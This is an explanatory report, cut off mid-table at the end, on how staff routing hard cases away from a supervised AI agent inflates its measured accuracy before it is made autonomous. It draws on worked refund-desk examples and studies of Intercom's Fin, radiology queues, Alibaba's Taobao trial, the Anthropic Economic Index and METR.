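# How human routing of hard cases inflates an AI agent's measured accuracy before it is made autonomous

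## How a supervised agent comes to be scored on easier cases

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by itself. On a refund desk, for example, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the company owes money and pays it. Companies often run such an agent under supervision first. Staff work beside it and approve its actions, and the company scores its work. If the score is good enough, someone decides to let the agent act without a human approving each action, a decision called the *promotion*. The weak point in this decision is that the same staff also influence which cases are scored.

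Suppose the refund desk gets a message from a furious customer who has written twice already and wants a large sum back. The clerk on shift decides not to leave it to the agent and answers it personally. Meanwhile, the agent works through a run of small claims for lost parcels. Its monthly report lists those claims and how many it got right, but leaves out the furious customer because the agent never had the case. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the score is accurate for the cases the agent handled. But it doesn't cover cases like the furious customer's, which the agent will have to handle once it works alone.

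The *case mix* is the make-up of a set of cases by type, difficulty and value. *Routing* is any decision, made by a rule or a person, about whether a case goes to the agent or to a human. *Delegated cases* are those that go to the agent, and the company computes its score on them. *Retained cases* are those that humans keep or receive, and the score leaves them out. *Coverage* is delegated cases as a share of all cases that arrive. *Measured accuracy* is the share of delegated cases that the agent got right, judged before any human correction. *Full-mix accuracy* is the share it would get right if it handled every case that arrives.

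A supervised record gives the agent's measured accuracy, which covers only the cases people delegated to it. Anyone about to give the agent the whole queue needs its full-mix accuracy, which covers all the cases. The two are equal if coverage is 100%, or if the agent would do as well on the cases people kept as on the ones they delegated. The clerk kept the furious customer's case because the agent seemed unlikely to do as well on it.

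An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. In mid-2026 the software company Intercom changed how it measures its customer-service agent, Fin, and stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no chance to answer. Intercom's help page gives an example of a month with 1,000 conversations, in which Fin was active in 750, had the chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. Fin's resolution rate for that month is 33% under the old definition (250 out of 750) and 50% under the new one (250 out of 500). A resolved conversation is not necessarily a correct one, but the arithmetic would be the same for accuracy. The change is reasonable for a manager who wants to know how well Fin answers the questions it gets. But someone deciding whether to make Fin autonomous also needs to know about the 500 conversations outside the new count. Some will be trivial,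 such as a customer who typed "Hi" and left. Intercom also reports an "involvement rate", here 50%, which is close to coverage, and a resolution rate means little to an approver without it.

### Four ways out of the record

The most visible way cases leave the agent's workload is through an *eligibility rule*, a written and enforced limit on which cases the agent may handle. A refund desk might bar the agent from claims above a certain sum. Such exclusions are usually well recorded. Fin's dashboard, for instance, groups the conversations Fin could not answer by the guidance or workflow that excluded them. An approver can read the rule and count the cases it removed. If the rule stays in force after promotion, the score does not mislead anyone about the excluded cases. It becomes misleading if the rule lapses at promotion and the old score is still presented.

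A clerk's choice to take a case before the agent starts is much harder to see. Where people and an agent share a queue, the clerk opens the case, and in the system it looks like any other case that a human closed. No field records that the clerk took it because it looked difficult. This is *hidden routing*, meaning routing by staff that no written rule requires and no report counts. People who run contact centres seem to regard it as normal. ICMI's *Why Your AI Pilot Succeeded, But Your Rollout Failed*, a trade article, lists "Edge cases get handled manually" among the comforts of a pilot without further comment. The article is opinion without data, and it concerns tools that assist human staff more than agents that replace them. It also points to a separate bias, which is that the employees who join a pilot tend to be volunteers or hand-picked, so their results partly reflect who they are.

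A human may also finish a case the agent began, which is called a *takeover*. Systems tend to log these. According to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, a conversation that a teammate takes from Fin is recorded as escalated, with the reason "Teammate took over", and Fin gets no credit for it. The label doesn't show why the teammate stepped in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at Alibaba, where the data do not classify worker-initiated takeovers as technical or emotional. Under Intercom's definitions, if a teammate steps in before Fin has had a chance to answer, the conversation is left out of the resolution rate. If the teammate steps in later, it counts as one that Fin did not resolve. Teammates who spot trouble early enough to step in before Fin answers therefore protect its score without meaning to.

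The last way hard cases leave the agent is through customers asking for a person. The request usually shows up as a handoff, so an approver can count it, but the log may not show what the customer's problem was. Fin's list of conversations that no longer count includes those where the customer asks for a teammate before asking any question, which leaves nothing in the agent's log to grade or even classify. People with complicated or upsetting problems probably ask for a human more often than people with a lost parcel. Customers can keep leaving the agent this way after it is promoted only if the company still offers a human.

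### Why staff keep the hard cases

A clerk can route cases this way without bad faith, and the simplest reason to do so is that the clerk answers for the outcome. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts from the observation that a worker can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. It models a worker who weighs the benefit of getting a task right against the loss from getting it wrong and the effort involved. If the agent plus a check is still less reliable than the worker alone, the model implies that delegation becomes less attractive as the worker's potential loss from a failure grows. The same clerk can therefore sensibly hand over a small claim and keep a large one without thinking about anybody's metrics.

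The model also implies that, for a given kind of task, the worker's best choice is almost always to delegate every time or never. Real clerks are less consistent, but to the extent that they behave this way, the agent's record will contain no large claims from angry customers, which is worse for an approver than having a small sample of them.

Staff also know where the agent is weak. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was easy to check, low in stakes, self-contained or dull, and to keep design decisions and strategic thinking for themselves. One engineer described sending throwaway code straight to Claude but doing anything conceptually difficult by hand. Anthropic compared these habits with a study by METR, a research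 nonprofit, of why AI sometimes helps experienced developers less than they expect. METR's reasons included large, complex codebases and work that depends on unwritten knowledge, which were close to the tasks Anthropic's staff said they did not delegate. So the staff were probably holding back the work Claude would have done worst, which would raise its measured accuracy. The evidence is self-reported and comes from programmers at an AI company in August 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the engineers themselves said that the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was changing.

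*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports an online survey of 289 people in the United States, whose willingness to hand a task to an AI agent depended heavily on the task. In their written answers, they tended to favour letting the AI do large parts of the work while they kept approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. These are stated preferences, and people may act differently when they are busy at work.

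Of these motives, time pressure has the least consistent effect on which cases reach the agent. Explaining a difficult case to an agent and checking its answer can take longer than dealing with the case. One engineer in the Anthropic interviews found it made more sense to "just go and do it myself" because Claude lacked so much of what the engineer knew about the team's code. But another did not use Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes, which leaves some of the *easy* work to people. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments and field studies in which workers relied more heavily on AI advice when tasks were harder. Hidden routing can therefore give an agent a harder mix of cases than the one that arrives, which makes its measured accuracy too low. The refund clerk's habit makes a promotion look safer than it is, but an approver has to establish that people on the desk in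 question share that habit.

### Evidence from radiology

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (2017), by Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence here on how workers choose among waiting cases, though it doesn't involve an AI agent. The study used records of 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. A system assigned scans at random to the doctors' individual queues, and according to Health Imaging's *Rads who march their own worklist beat*, doctors were expected to read them first in, first out. The researchers counted a deviation whenever a doctor took a case other than the one at the head of the queue.

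Doctors pulled forward cases that were similar to one another and cases they expected to finish quickly, and did so more as they gained experience. In their online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues test the result in several other ways on 2,408,218 cases and show that doctors also deviated from the queue more when it was longer and more varied. Health Imaging reports that reordering made reading times 13% longer, partly because choosing takes time. The researchers estimated that sticking to the queue would have saved 2,494 hours a year.

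For the refund desk, this shows that skilled people with discretion sort their work by expected effort, and that they do it more as they become more senior. The radiology study covers the order in which doctors read the scans in their own queues, so it does not show them passing work to somebody else. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2017) also points out that the study looked at which tasks were shortest on average for each doctor, and did not assess whether one task was easier than another.

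KC and colleagues studied how doctors choose patients from a shared queue. They took two years of data from the emergency department of a large city hospital, covering over 90,000 patient encounters, and reconstructed which patients were waiting each time a doctor chose one. Doctors were more likely to choose easier patients when the department was busier. Pay can have a similar effect. WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) describes radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a common pool. They took lower-priority scans that paid well for the work involved, while higher-priority scans that paid less relative to the work were left waiting.

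In these shared queues, people took the attractive work for themselves. An agent sharing such a queue would get the leftovers, and its score would suffer. The refund clerk has a reason to give the agent the easy claims and keep the hard ones, because the agent clears the easy claims at no effort to the clerk, who still has to answer for the ones it gets wrong. A desk that pays clerks for each case they close could easily produce the opposite pattern, so it helps to know the pay scheme before interpreting the score.

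### Routing and review

On the day an agent is made autonomous, staff often stop both choosing which cases it gets and checking each thing it does. From here on, this report discusses the first practice, routing. The second, *review*, distorts the agent's apparent performance in a different way.

Intercom's help page *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes a typical review step for its agent, Fin. The agent pauses before an action such as paying a refund or closing an account, a person approves or declines, and the agent continues. A case reviewed this way is still a delegated case. Review changes what the customer receives, but it doesn't affect measured accuracy if the company grades the agent's work before anyone corrects it. Many dashboards don't measure this. Intercom credits Fin with a resolution when a teammate approves its draft, and also when the teammate supplies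 the answer and Fin sends it. Intercom doesn't report individual decisions at the approval step, so a company that wants to know how often its staff declined must keep its own log.

Huang and colleagues treat delegating and checking as separate choices, and their formula helps to keep the two apart. In simplified notation, let *d* be the probability that the worker delegates a task, *h* the human's chance of getting it right, *a* the agent's chance, and *c* the chance that a check catches an error by the agent, after which the human redoes the task. Then:

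success = (1 − *d*)·*h* + *d*·*a* + *d*·(1 − *a*)·*c*·*h*

The paper's illustrative accuracies are 0.75 for the human and 0.65 for the agent. If the worker delegates everything and the check catches 80% of errors, customers get a correct result 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 86% of the time. Review contributes 21 percentage points of that, so without the check the figure falls to 65%. The agent's measured accuracy was 65% throughout, and an approver who had looked at it instead of at outcomes would have expected this drop.

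Routing changes *a* itself, the agent's chance of success, because *a* is an average over the mix of cases the agent receives. This cannot happen in the basic version of the model, where all tasks are equally difficult, but the paper also has an extension in which difficulty varies, as it does in real work. Grading the agent's work before it is corrected deals with the review problem but not with this one, because the agent never received the hard cases.

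If nobody responds to Fin's approval request in time, the procedure ends and the conversation escalates, so a human finishes the case instead of only reviewing it. Under the setting where a teammate reviews Fin's draft reply, Fin sends the draft unchecked if the time limit runs out.

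## How much routing can inflate the score

If staff keep the hard cases, an agent's measured accuracy is higher than its full-mix accuracy, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Full-mix accuracy is an average of the agent's accuracy on delegated and on retained cases, and each group counts in proportion to its size:

full-mix accuracy = coverage × accuracy on delegated cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on retained cases

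Since measured accuracy is accuracy on delegated cases, subtracting both sides of the equation from it gives:

measured accuracy − full-mix accuracy = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy on delegated cases − accuracy on retained cases)

The left side is the inflation. On the right, 1 − coverage is the share of arriving cases that staff keep, and the second bracket is the agent's accuracy on delegated cases minus the accuracy it would have on retained ones, which nobody has observed. If the agent would be 20 points less accurate on retained cases, its score is 1 point too high when staff keep 5% of arriving cases and 10 points too high when they keep half.

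Survey statisticians use the same formula for nonresponse. Seastrom, Kaufman and Lee's *Evaluating the Impact of Imputations for Item Nonresponse* gives the bias of a survey average as the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors send only some patients for the test that settles whether a diagnosis was right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links verification bias to the machine-learning problem of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

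Measured gaps of this kind can be large. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For 375 of those cases, they reported each system's accuracy overall and on the half where it stated the most confidence. Every system was more accurate on its confident half, by 3.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% right overall and 83.7% on its confident half, which by the formula leaves about 61% for the rest. These cases were sorted by the systems' own stated confidence, and staff might sort them better or worse.

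### A refund desk in numbers

The refund desk below is an invented example. It receives 10,000 cases a month, and the agent's accuracy depends only on the type of case.

| Type of case | Arriving | Agent's accuracy | Delegated | Retained | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 97% | 6,650 | 350 | $50 |
| Ambiguous | 2,000 | 80% | 800 | 1,200 | $100 |
| High-value | 1,000 | 70% | 50 | 950 | $2,000 |

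Staff delegate 7,500 of 10,000 cases, so coverage is 75%. The agent gets about 7,125 of them right, for a measured accuracy of 95.0%. It would have been right on 78.6% of the 2,500 cases that staff kept, which makes its full-mix accuracy 90.9%. Routing therefore inflates the score by 4.1 points, which is the 16.4-point difference in accuracy between delegated and kept cases multiplied by the 25% of cases that staff kept.

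With accuracy four points lower and a third more cases, the agent's errors rise from about 375 a month under supervision to 910 when it handles everything. An approver who trusted the 95.0% score would expect about 500 errors on the whole queue. The other 410 come from the harder case mix, which the score doesn't reflect.

The company's total errors rise by less than the agent's, since staff also get some of the retained cases wrong. If staff were wrong on 10% of those cases, they and the agent together were already making about 625 errors a month. The staff error rate has to be measured on the retained cases. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, the cases a policy sends to humans may be systematically harder, so people's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on those cases.

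The example also assumes that the agent is equally accurate on delegated and retained cases of the same type. If staff keep the hardest large claims, the agent's accuracy on the full mix is lower than 90.9%.

### Counting money instead of cases

An error rate counts a $50 mistake and a $2,000 mistake equally. If each wrong decision costs the full value of the case, the supervised agent's errors cost about $56,000 a month and the autonomous agent's cost $650,500. The cost rises nearly twelvefold, although the error rate less than doubles, from 5.0% to 9.1%. High-value claims account for $600,000 of the autonomous agent's total.

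The desk's coverage is 75% by number of cases but only about 20% by value, because the delegated cases carry $512,500 of the $2.55 million total. The inflation formula still works if each case is weighted by its value. Measured accuracy is then 89.1% and full-mix accuracy is 74.5%, so the score is 14.6 points too high instead of 4.1.

The record has the least data on high-value claims, which matter most here. It contains only 50 of them a month, of which the agent got 35 right, so a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 56% to 81%. Even if those 50 are typical of the other 950, the monthly cost of high-value errors after promotion could be anywhere from about $380,000 to $880,000.

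Weighting tasks by price can also change which agent looks better. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, tested AI models on 100 office tasks and estimated the market price of each task. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score, 17.91 against 17.51 for Qwen3.7-Plus. When tasks were weighted by price, Qwen3.7-Plus led by 106.50 to 93.51. GLM-5.2's lead in average score was too small to mean much on 100 tasks, but someone choosing by that score would have picked the model that did worse on the expensive tasks.

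Practitioners supplied the prices for about a fifth of the tasks in that test, and experts estimated the rest. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of systems and benchmarks for AI agents at work, therefore recommends that anyone who reports a price-weighted score state where the weights come from. A refund desk would also have to estimate the price of some errors. Paying a false $2,000 claim loses $2,000 unless the company can recover the money, while refusing a valid one might lose a customer, or might only cause a second email and a late payment.

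### More data from the same routing

An approver who doubts the 95.0% score won't get a more accurate one from a longer trial if staff keep routing cases the same way. The longer trial only narrows the confidence interval. After one month and 7,500 delegated cases, the 95% interval runs from 94.5% to 95.5%. After a year and 90,000 cases, it runs from about 94.9% to 95.1%, but full-mix accuracy is still 90.9%. The interval accounts for random variation in which delegated cases came up, but not for the fact that staff chose which cases to delegate.

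Seastrom and colleagues show how far a bias undermines a confidence interval by dividing the bias by the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. On the refund desk, this ratio is about 16 after a month and 57 after a year. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) named the effect the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Meng's example was polling for the 2016 US presidential election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found the same pattern in 2024. Chooi compared Donald Trump's actual vote in each state with estimates from a survey of 60,000 people that had not yet been weighted to match the election result. The estimates fell within the usual confidence intervals in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard errors in California and Texas, which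 had the largest samples.

Chooi also calculated that a random sample of at most 19 people would have given as good an estimate as the 4,222 respondents in Texas, and that at most 17 would have matched the 88 in Wyoming. For the refund desk, the same calculation gives 49 cases. If they were drawn at random from the whole queue and graded properly, they would typically come as close to the agent's full-mix accuracy as the 7,500 delegated cases do, and a year of delegated cases would do no better.

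A larger sample can even give a less accurate estimate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India in 2021, both of which overstated how many adults had received a first dose. The survey with about 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while the one with about 2,700, which had a designed sample, was off by 14%.

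### Improvement without a better agent

Routing rarely stays the same for long, because staff learn where the agent fails. Suppose the refund desk starts by delegating every case, and its clerks then begin to take back the ones that go badly, while the agent itself stays the same.

| Month | Routine / ambiguous / high-value cases delegated | Coverage | Measured accuracy | Agent's correct cases as a share of all cases |
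|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 | 100% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 7,000 / 1,600 / 500 | 91% | 92.5% | 84.2% |
| 6 | 6,650 / 800 / 50 | 75% | 95.0% | 71.3% |

Over five months, the agent's score rises by four points and its errors fall from 910 a month to about 375 because the clerks have become better at keeping hard cases away from it. A manager who follows only the score could easily credit a new prompt or better documentation instead, and wrongly conclude that the agent is ready to work alone.

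The last column, which is coverage multiplied by measured accuracy, falls throughout. Intercom reports a similar figure for its agent Fin, the "Automation Rate", which is resolved conversations as a share of all conversations. In the company's example, the new counting rules raised Fin's resolution rate but left its automation rate at 25%. Coverage multiplied by accuracy can fall without the agent getting worse, since people may have kept more cases. But if the score rises while this figure falls, the approver should ask which cases left the agent's workload.

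This check requires a complete count of the cases that arrived. Intercom warns that Fin's involvement rate can show as 100% when Intercom's system doesn't record the customer's full support volume. The automation rate then equals the resolution rate, and coverage appears complete because both counts omit the unrecorded cases.

Scoring each type of case separately would also have shown that the improvement on this desk was false, since the scores stay at 97%, 80% and 70% throughout. These scores are less reliable if clerks also pick out the harder cases within a type.

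### Comparing teams

If two desks have the same agent and the same arrivals, the one that keeps its hard cases for humans can report 95.0% accuracy while the one that delegates everything reports 90.9%. A better agent can also score lower than a worse one. If the second desk had an agent that was right on 98% of routine cases, 84% of ambiguous ones and 76% of high-value ones, that agent would score 93.0% on the whole queue, two points below the worse agent on the selective desk.

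Hospitals face the same problem when comparing doctors. In *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, Chang and Obermeyer (2020) studied 294,915 visits to an emergency department where doctors could choose whom to see next. They ranked 62 doctors by their patients' average charges, then adjusted for each doctor's tendency to pick older, sicker or more urgent patients. The adjustment moved 48 of the 62 into a different fifth of the ranking, including 9 of the 12 who had been in the most expensive fifth.

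Between midnight and 7 am, a single doctor was on duty and had to see every patient. Chang and Obermeyer found no statistically significant differences in the age, urgency or other illnesses of the patients different doctors saw in those hours. This supports their view that doctors' choice of patients caused the daytime differences, though only 14% of visits fell in those hours, too few to detect smaller differences. The study concerns charges at one hospital and doesn't measure whether the doctors were right, but it shows that a ranking may mean little when the people ranked choose their own cases.

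Comparing two agents on selected cases is no safer. In the hospital-record audits, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of all cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. On the half of cases where each was most confident, GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% and Sonnet 5 scored 83.7%. Sonnet 5 scored higher there mainly because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right, but a buyer who saw only those scores would think it was clearly more accurate.

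### When the inflation disappears or reverses

An approver cannot tell from coverage alone how much a score is inflated. If the refund clerks kept every fourth case regardless of its content, coverage would be 75% and measured accuracy would still be about 90.9%. The score is inflated only if the retained cases are, on average, harder for the agent than the delegated ones. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) gives the same condition for surveys, and cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias.

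A score can also be right by accident. Suppose the clerks keep all 1,000 high-value claims and 3,400 routine ones that they can clear quickly. Removing the hard cases raises the agent's score and removing the easy ones lowers it by the same amount, so the agent scores 90.9% on the rest, which is its true accuracy on the full mix. But its errors under supervision cost only about $45,000 a month, compared with $650,500 on the whole queue. The approver would find nothing wrong with the accuracy figure but would still badly underestimate the cost of the agent's errors once it handles every claim.

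If staff keep mostly easy cases, the agent's score is too low. If clerks kept 2,500 routine claims and delegated the rest, the agent's measured accuracy would be 88.9%, two percentage points below its accuracy on the full mix. Chang and Obermeyer found that doctors shifted towards easier patients as the doctors tired. Patients seen at the end of a shift were on average five years younger than those seen at the start, and their odds of being in the two most urgent categories were about half as high. If clerks also shift towards easier claims as they tire, the agent's score could be too high in the morning and too low in the evening.

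The bias can also reverse because people and AI models find different things hard. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a set of tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models were always right when they added three numbers, a task economists had treated as demanding, but their accuracy averaged only 27.2% when they counted the zeros in a grid and 37.0% when they copied a string of symbols. A clerk might keep a claim with a long invoice because adding it up is tedious, and so leave an easy success out of the agent's score.

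These averages include weak models, and the best one tested counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, so these gaps may close quickly. Other tests also find that how hard people find an item only partly predicts whether models get it wrong. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children and found that children did relatively better at addition and relatively worse at fractions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles and found a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard people found an item and how often models missed it, where 1 would mean identical order.

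Both comparisons found mostly positive correlations, so an agent's score will usually still rise when clerks keep the cases people find hard, though by less than the clerks might expect. The inflation is likely to be larger where clerks have watched the agent for months and keep the cases *it* gets wrong.

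## What field data show about selective use of AI

Staff seldom record when they handle a case themselves because they expect an AI agent to fail at it, so the habit is hard to study in the field. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has data on something similar. In August 2024 it tested an AI agent in customer-service chats on Taobao, its main shopping site, and logged every chat that a human supervisor took over from the agent. Wang and colleagues published an analysis of the results in May 2026.

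### Who finished the chats at Alibaba

Alibaba picked 647 customer-service workers at random. It had 302 of them supervise the agent alongside their other chats, while the other 345 worked without it. Together they account for 680,676 chats. Only chats about standard problems were eligible for the agent, and these made up 5.8% of the total. The rest went to humans. Because the system sorted the chats, workers had little chance to keep a hard one from the agent before the chat began.

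The agent often failed to finish the chats it did get. Monitoring software handed a chat to the supervisor if the problem was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful about the service (an emotional one). Supervisors could also take over on their own judgement. Wang and colleagues used details such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message to match 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled alone. The table compares the two sets of chats on customers' ratings, from one to five, and on how often customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

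| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Rating, compared with human chats | Repeat contact, compared with human chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 0.93 lower | 6.0 points higher |
| Supervisor took over on own judgement | 12.3% | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |

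Only 5.8% of all chats were eligible for the agent, and it finished 35.0% of its chats without a human, so it handled about 2% of all chats alone. The finding that customers came back no more often after these chats than after human ones applies only to that 2%.

Those chats were also an unusual sample of Taobao's work. Payment questions made up 73% of them but 7% of all chats, while after-sales problems made up 3% of them and 47% of all chats. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone opened with about eight words on average, compared with 13 in the technical escalations. The agent's unaided record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how it handles short payment questions and very little about how it handles after-sales problems.

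Even on these chats, it isn't clear how well the agent did. Customers rated them much lower than human chats but came back no more often, and Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's style more than its answers. That may be right, but only about one chat in six was rated, and repeat contact is a rough measure because customers came back after 43% of all chats in the study. Across all eligible chats, the rise in repeat contact was 2.3 points and not statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by worker and day, but 2.5 points and significant when they analysed it by worker and hour. The main result does not prove that the agent solved problems as well as people did.

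Taobao's overall averages would have been almost useless to a manager evaluating the agent. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on eligible chats but rose by 0.09 points on the much more numerous ineligible ones, apparently because workers with an agent to help them could give those chats more attention. As a result, the average over all chats barely changed.

The supervisors' own takeovers most closely resemble hidden routing. Of the chats that the software had not escalated, supervisors took over 1,362, or about a quarter, and left 3,874 for the agent to finish. Some of the chats they took over might have triggered an escalation later. Alibaba paid workers the same for an eligible chat whoever finished it, so supervisors who stepped in did extra work for no extra money. Wang and colleagues say that supervisors often stepped in at early signs of frustration or technical difficulty. Nobody knows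 how many of those chats the agent would have got right.

Unlike hidden routing, these takeovers appear in the log, and they happened after the agent had begun. Alibaba made most of the selection by a formal rule, which kept the agent away from 94.2% of chats. The experiment never removed that rule or the escalations. The day after it ended, Alibaba extended the system to all its workers, which added supervisors, so the agent was still not tested without them. The agent was a 2024 system, and a current one would probably finish more chats alone.

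### Tasks that users choose for Claude

People who use Anthropic's Claude usually decide for themselves what to give it, without an eligibility rule. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Claude succeeded in a sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The samples come from one week in November 2025, when the main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

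The researchers had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed to do it alone. They grouped the results by type of work and estimated the task length at which Claude's success rate falls to 50%. On the API, that length was about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so slowly with task length that they had to extrapolate a linear trend to reach 50%, at about 19 hours.

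METR had estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours for the same model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays skilled people to do most of a fixed set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which this chance is 50%. METR decides which tasks the agent gets, so nobody can hold back the ones it would probably fail.

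Appel and colleagues suggest that selective use explains part of the gap, because if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rates will overstate what Claude could do on the full range of tasks. Anthropic (2026) calls this a form of selection bias in its summary of the report. The researchers' other explanation is that people on Claude.ai can split a long task into steps and correct Claude as they go. That explanation can't account for the API result in the same way, because the API data consist of single exchanges. API users have a different reason to be selective, since they look for work that is easy to automate.

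The gap between 2 and 3.5 hours is weak evidence of selection, though. METR (2026) puts the error in its time horizons at roughly a factor of two in each direction, so a true value of 3.5 hours would not be surprising. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight than for its mostly software-based tasks, and users bring many tasks that METR doesn't test, such as office administration and coursework.

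A larger problem is that Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. Appel and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and found them right in direction, though not exact. But even small errors matter, because the API's success rate falls only from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to 45% on tasks of five hours or more, roughly three points for each extra hour. If Claude's verdicts were five points too generous, the 50% mark would move from 3.5 hours to about 2, and the gap with METR would disappear. The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is harder to explain away, but it is even more sensitive to this kind of error because success there declines more slowly with task length.

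A refund clerk who keeps a difficult claim is doing much the same as a user who doesn't ask Claude. No rule requires either choice, and no log records it. The Economic Index doesn't count the tasks users kept to themselves, so it can't be used to calculate coverage, and METR's tasks aren't a sample of the work those users had to do. The difference between the two time horizons therefore isn't an estimate of the inflation. Estimating that would require Claude's success rate on the tasks its users withheld.

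Users' choices can also hide a model's improvement. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not score higher in data like theirs, because people may give it harder versions of similar tasks. Users may also send harder work to the better of two models. In a later edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that users favoured Opus, then its most capable class of model, for work that pays more. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus more often than average for coding and less often for tutoring. If the better-paid work is also harder for AI, Opus's success rate in use will understate its lead over cheaper models.

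### When people withhold the AI's best tasks

METR encountered the opposite bias when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reported that it did not trust the second study's result.

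Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to join the study for the same reason. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

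In METR's raw estimates, AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true reductions were probably larger but can't tell by how much.

A few missing tasks can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit, but they withhold one task in ten, on which it would save 90%. If every task counts equally, the true average saving is about 13%, roughly three times the measured one. The same arithmetic applies when humans take an agent's hard cases, except that the missing cases raise the agent's measured accuracy instead of lowering it. METR's 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks, so the real effect might be smaller or larger than in this example.

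Random assignment did not protect the study from selection bias, because the developers had already chosen which tasks could be assigned. A refund desk would have the same problem if clerks nominated claims for a trial and the company then randomly split those claims between the agent and people. The comparison would be fair for the nominated claims, but the company would learn nothing about the others. Clerks might leave out the dangerous claims, which would make the agent look better than it is. If they rely on the agent for tedious claims, they might leave those out instead, because they might have to do them by hand, and the agent would look worse than it is.

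METR's study has other weaknesses. METR paid developers $50 an hour, a third of the rate in the first study, which probably made them choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The study also measured speed, not accuracy. Still, it is a rare case of people admitting that they shaped the sample, and it shows that an approver has to ask staff why they hold work back before deciding whether the score is too high or too low.

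### The mix of work in pull requests

An AI's results also vary with the kind of work people give it. Appel and colleagues found that Claude judged itself successful in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life and 61% of those about software development. On GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, human maintainers decide whether to accept, or "merge", a proposed change to a project's code, called a pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, of which maintainers merged 71.5%. The rate was 84% for changes to documentation and 55% for changes meant to improve performance, such as making a program run faster.

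*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) breaks the same requests down by agent and by kind of work, so one can calculate the effect of a different case mix while keeping the agent the same. The table shows the main categories for two of the agents, Cognition's Devin and OpenAI's Codex.

| Kind of work | Devin: requests | Devin: merged | Codex: requests | Codex: merged |
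|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 620 | 71% | 2,570 | 92% |
| New features | 1,904 | 54% | 10,019 | 81% |
| Bug fixes | 1,249 | 43% | 4,338 | 82% |
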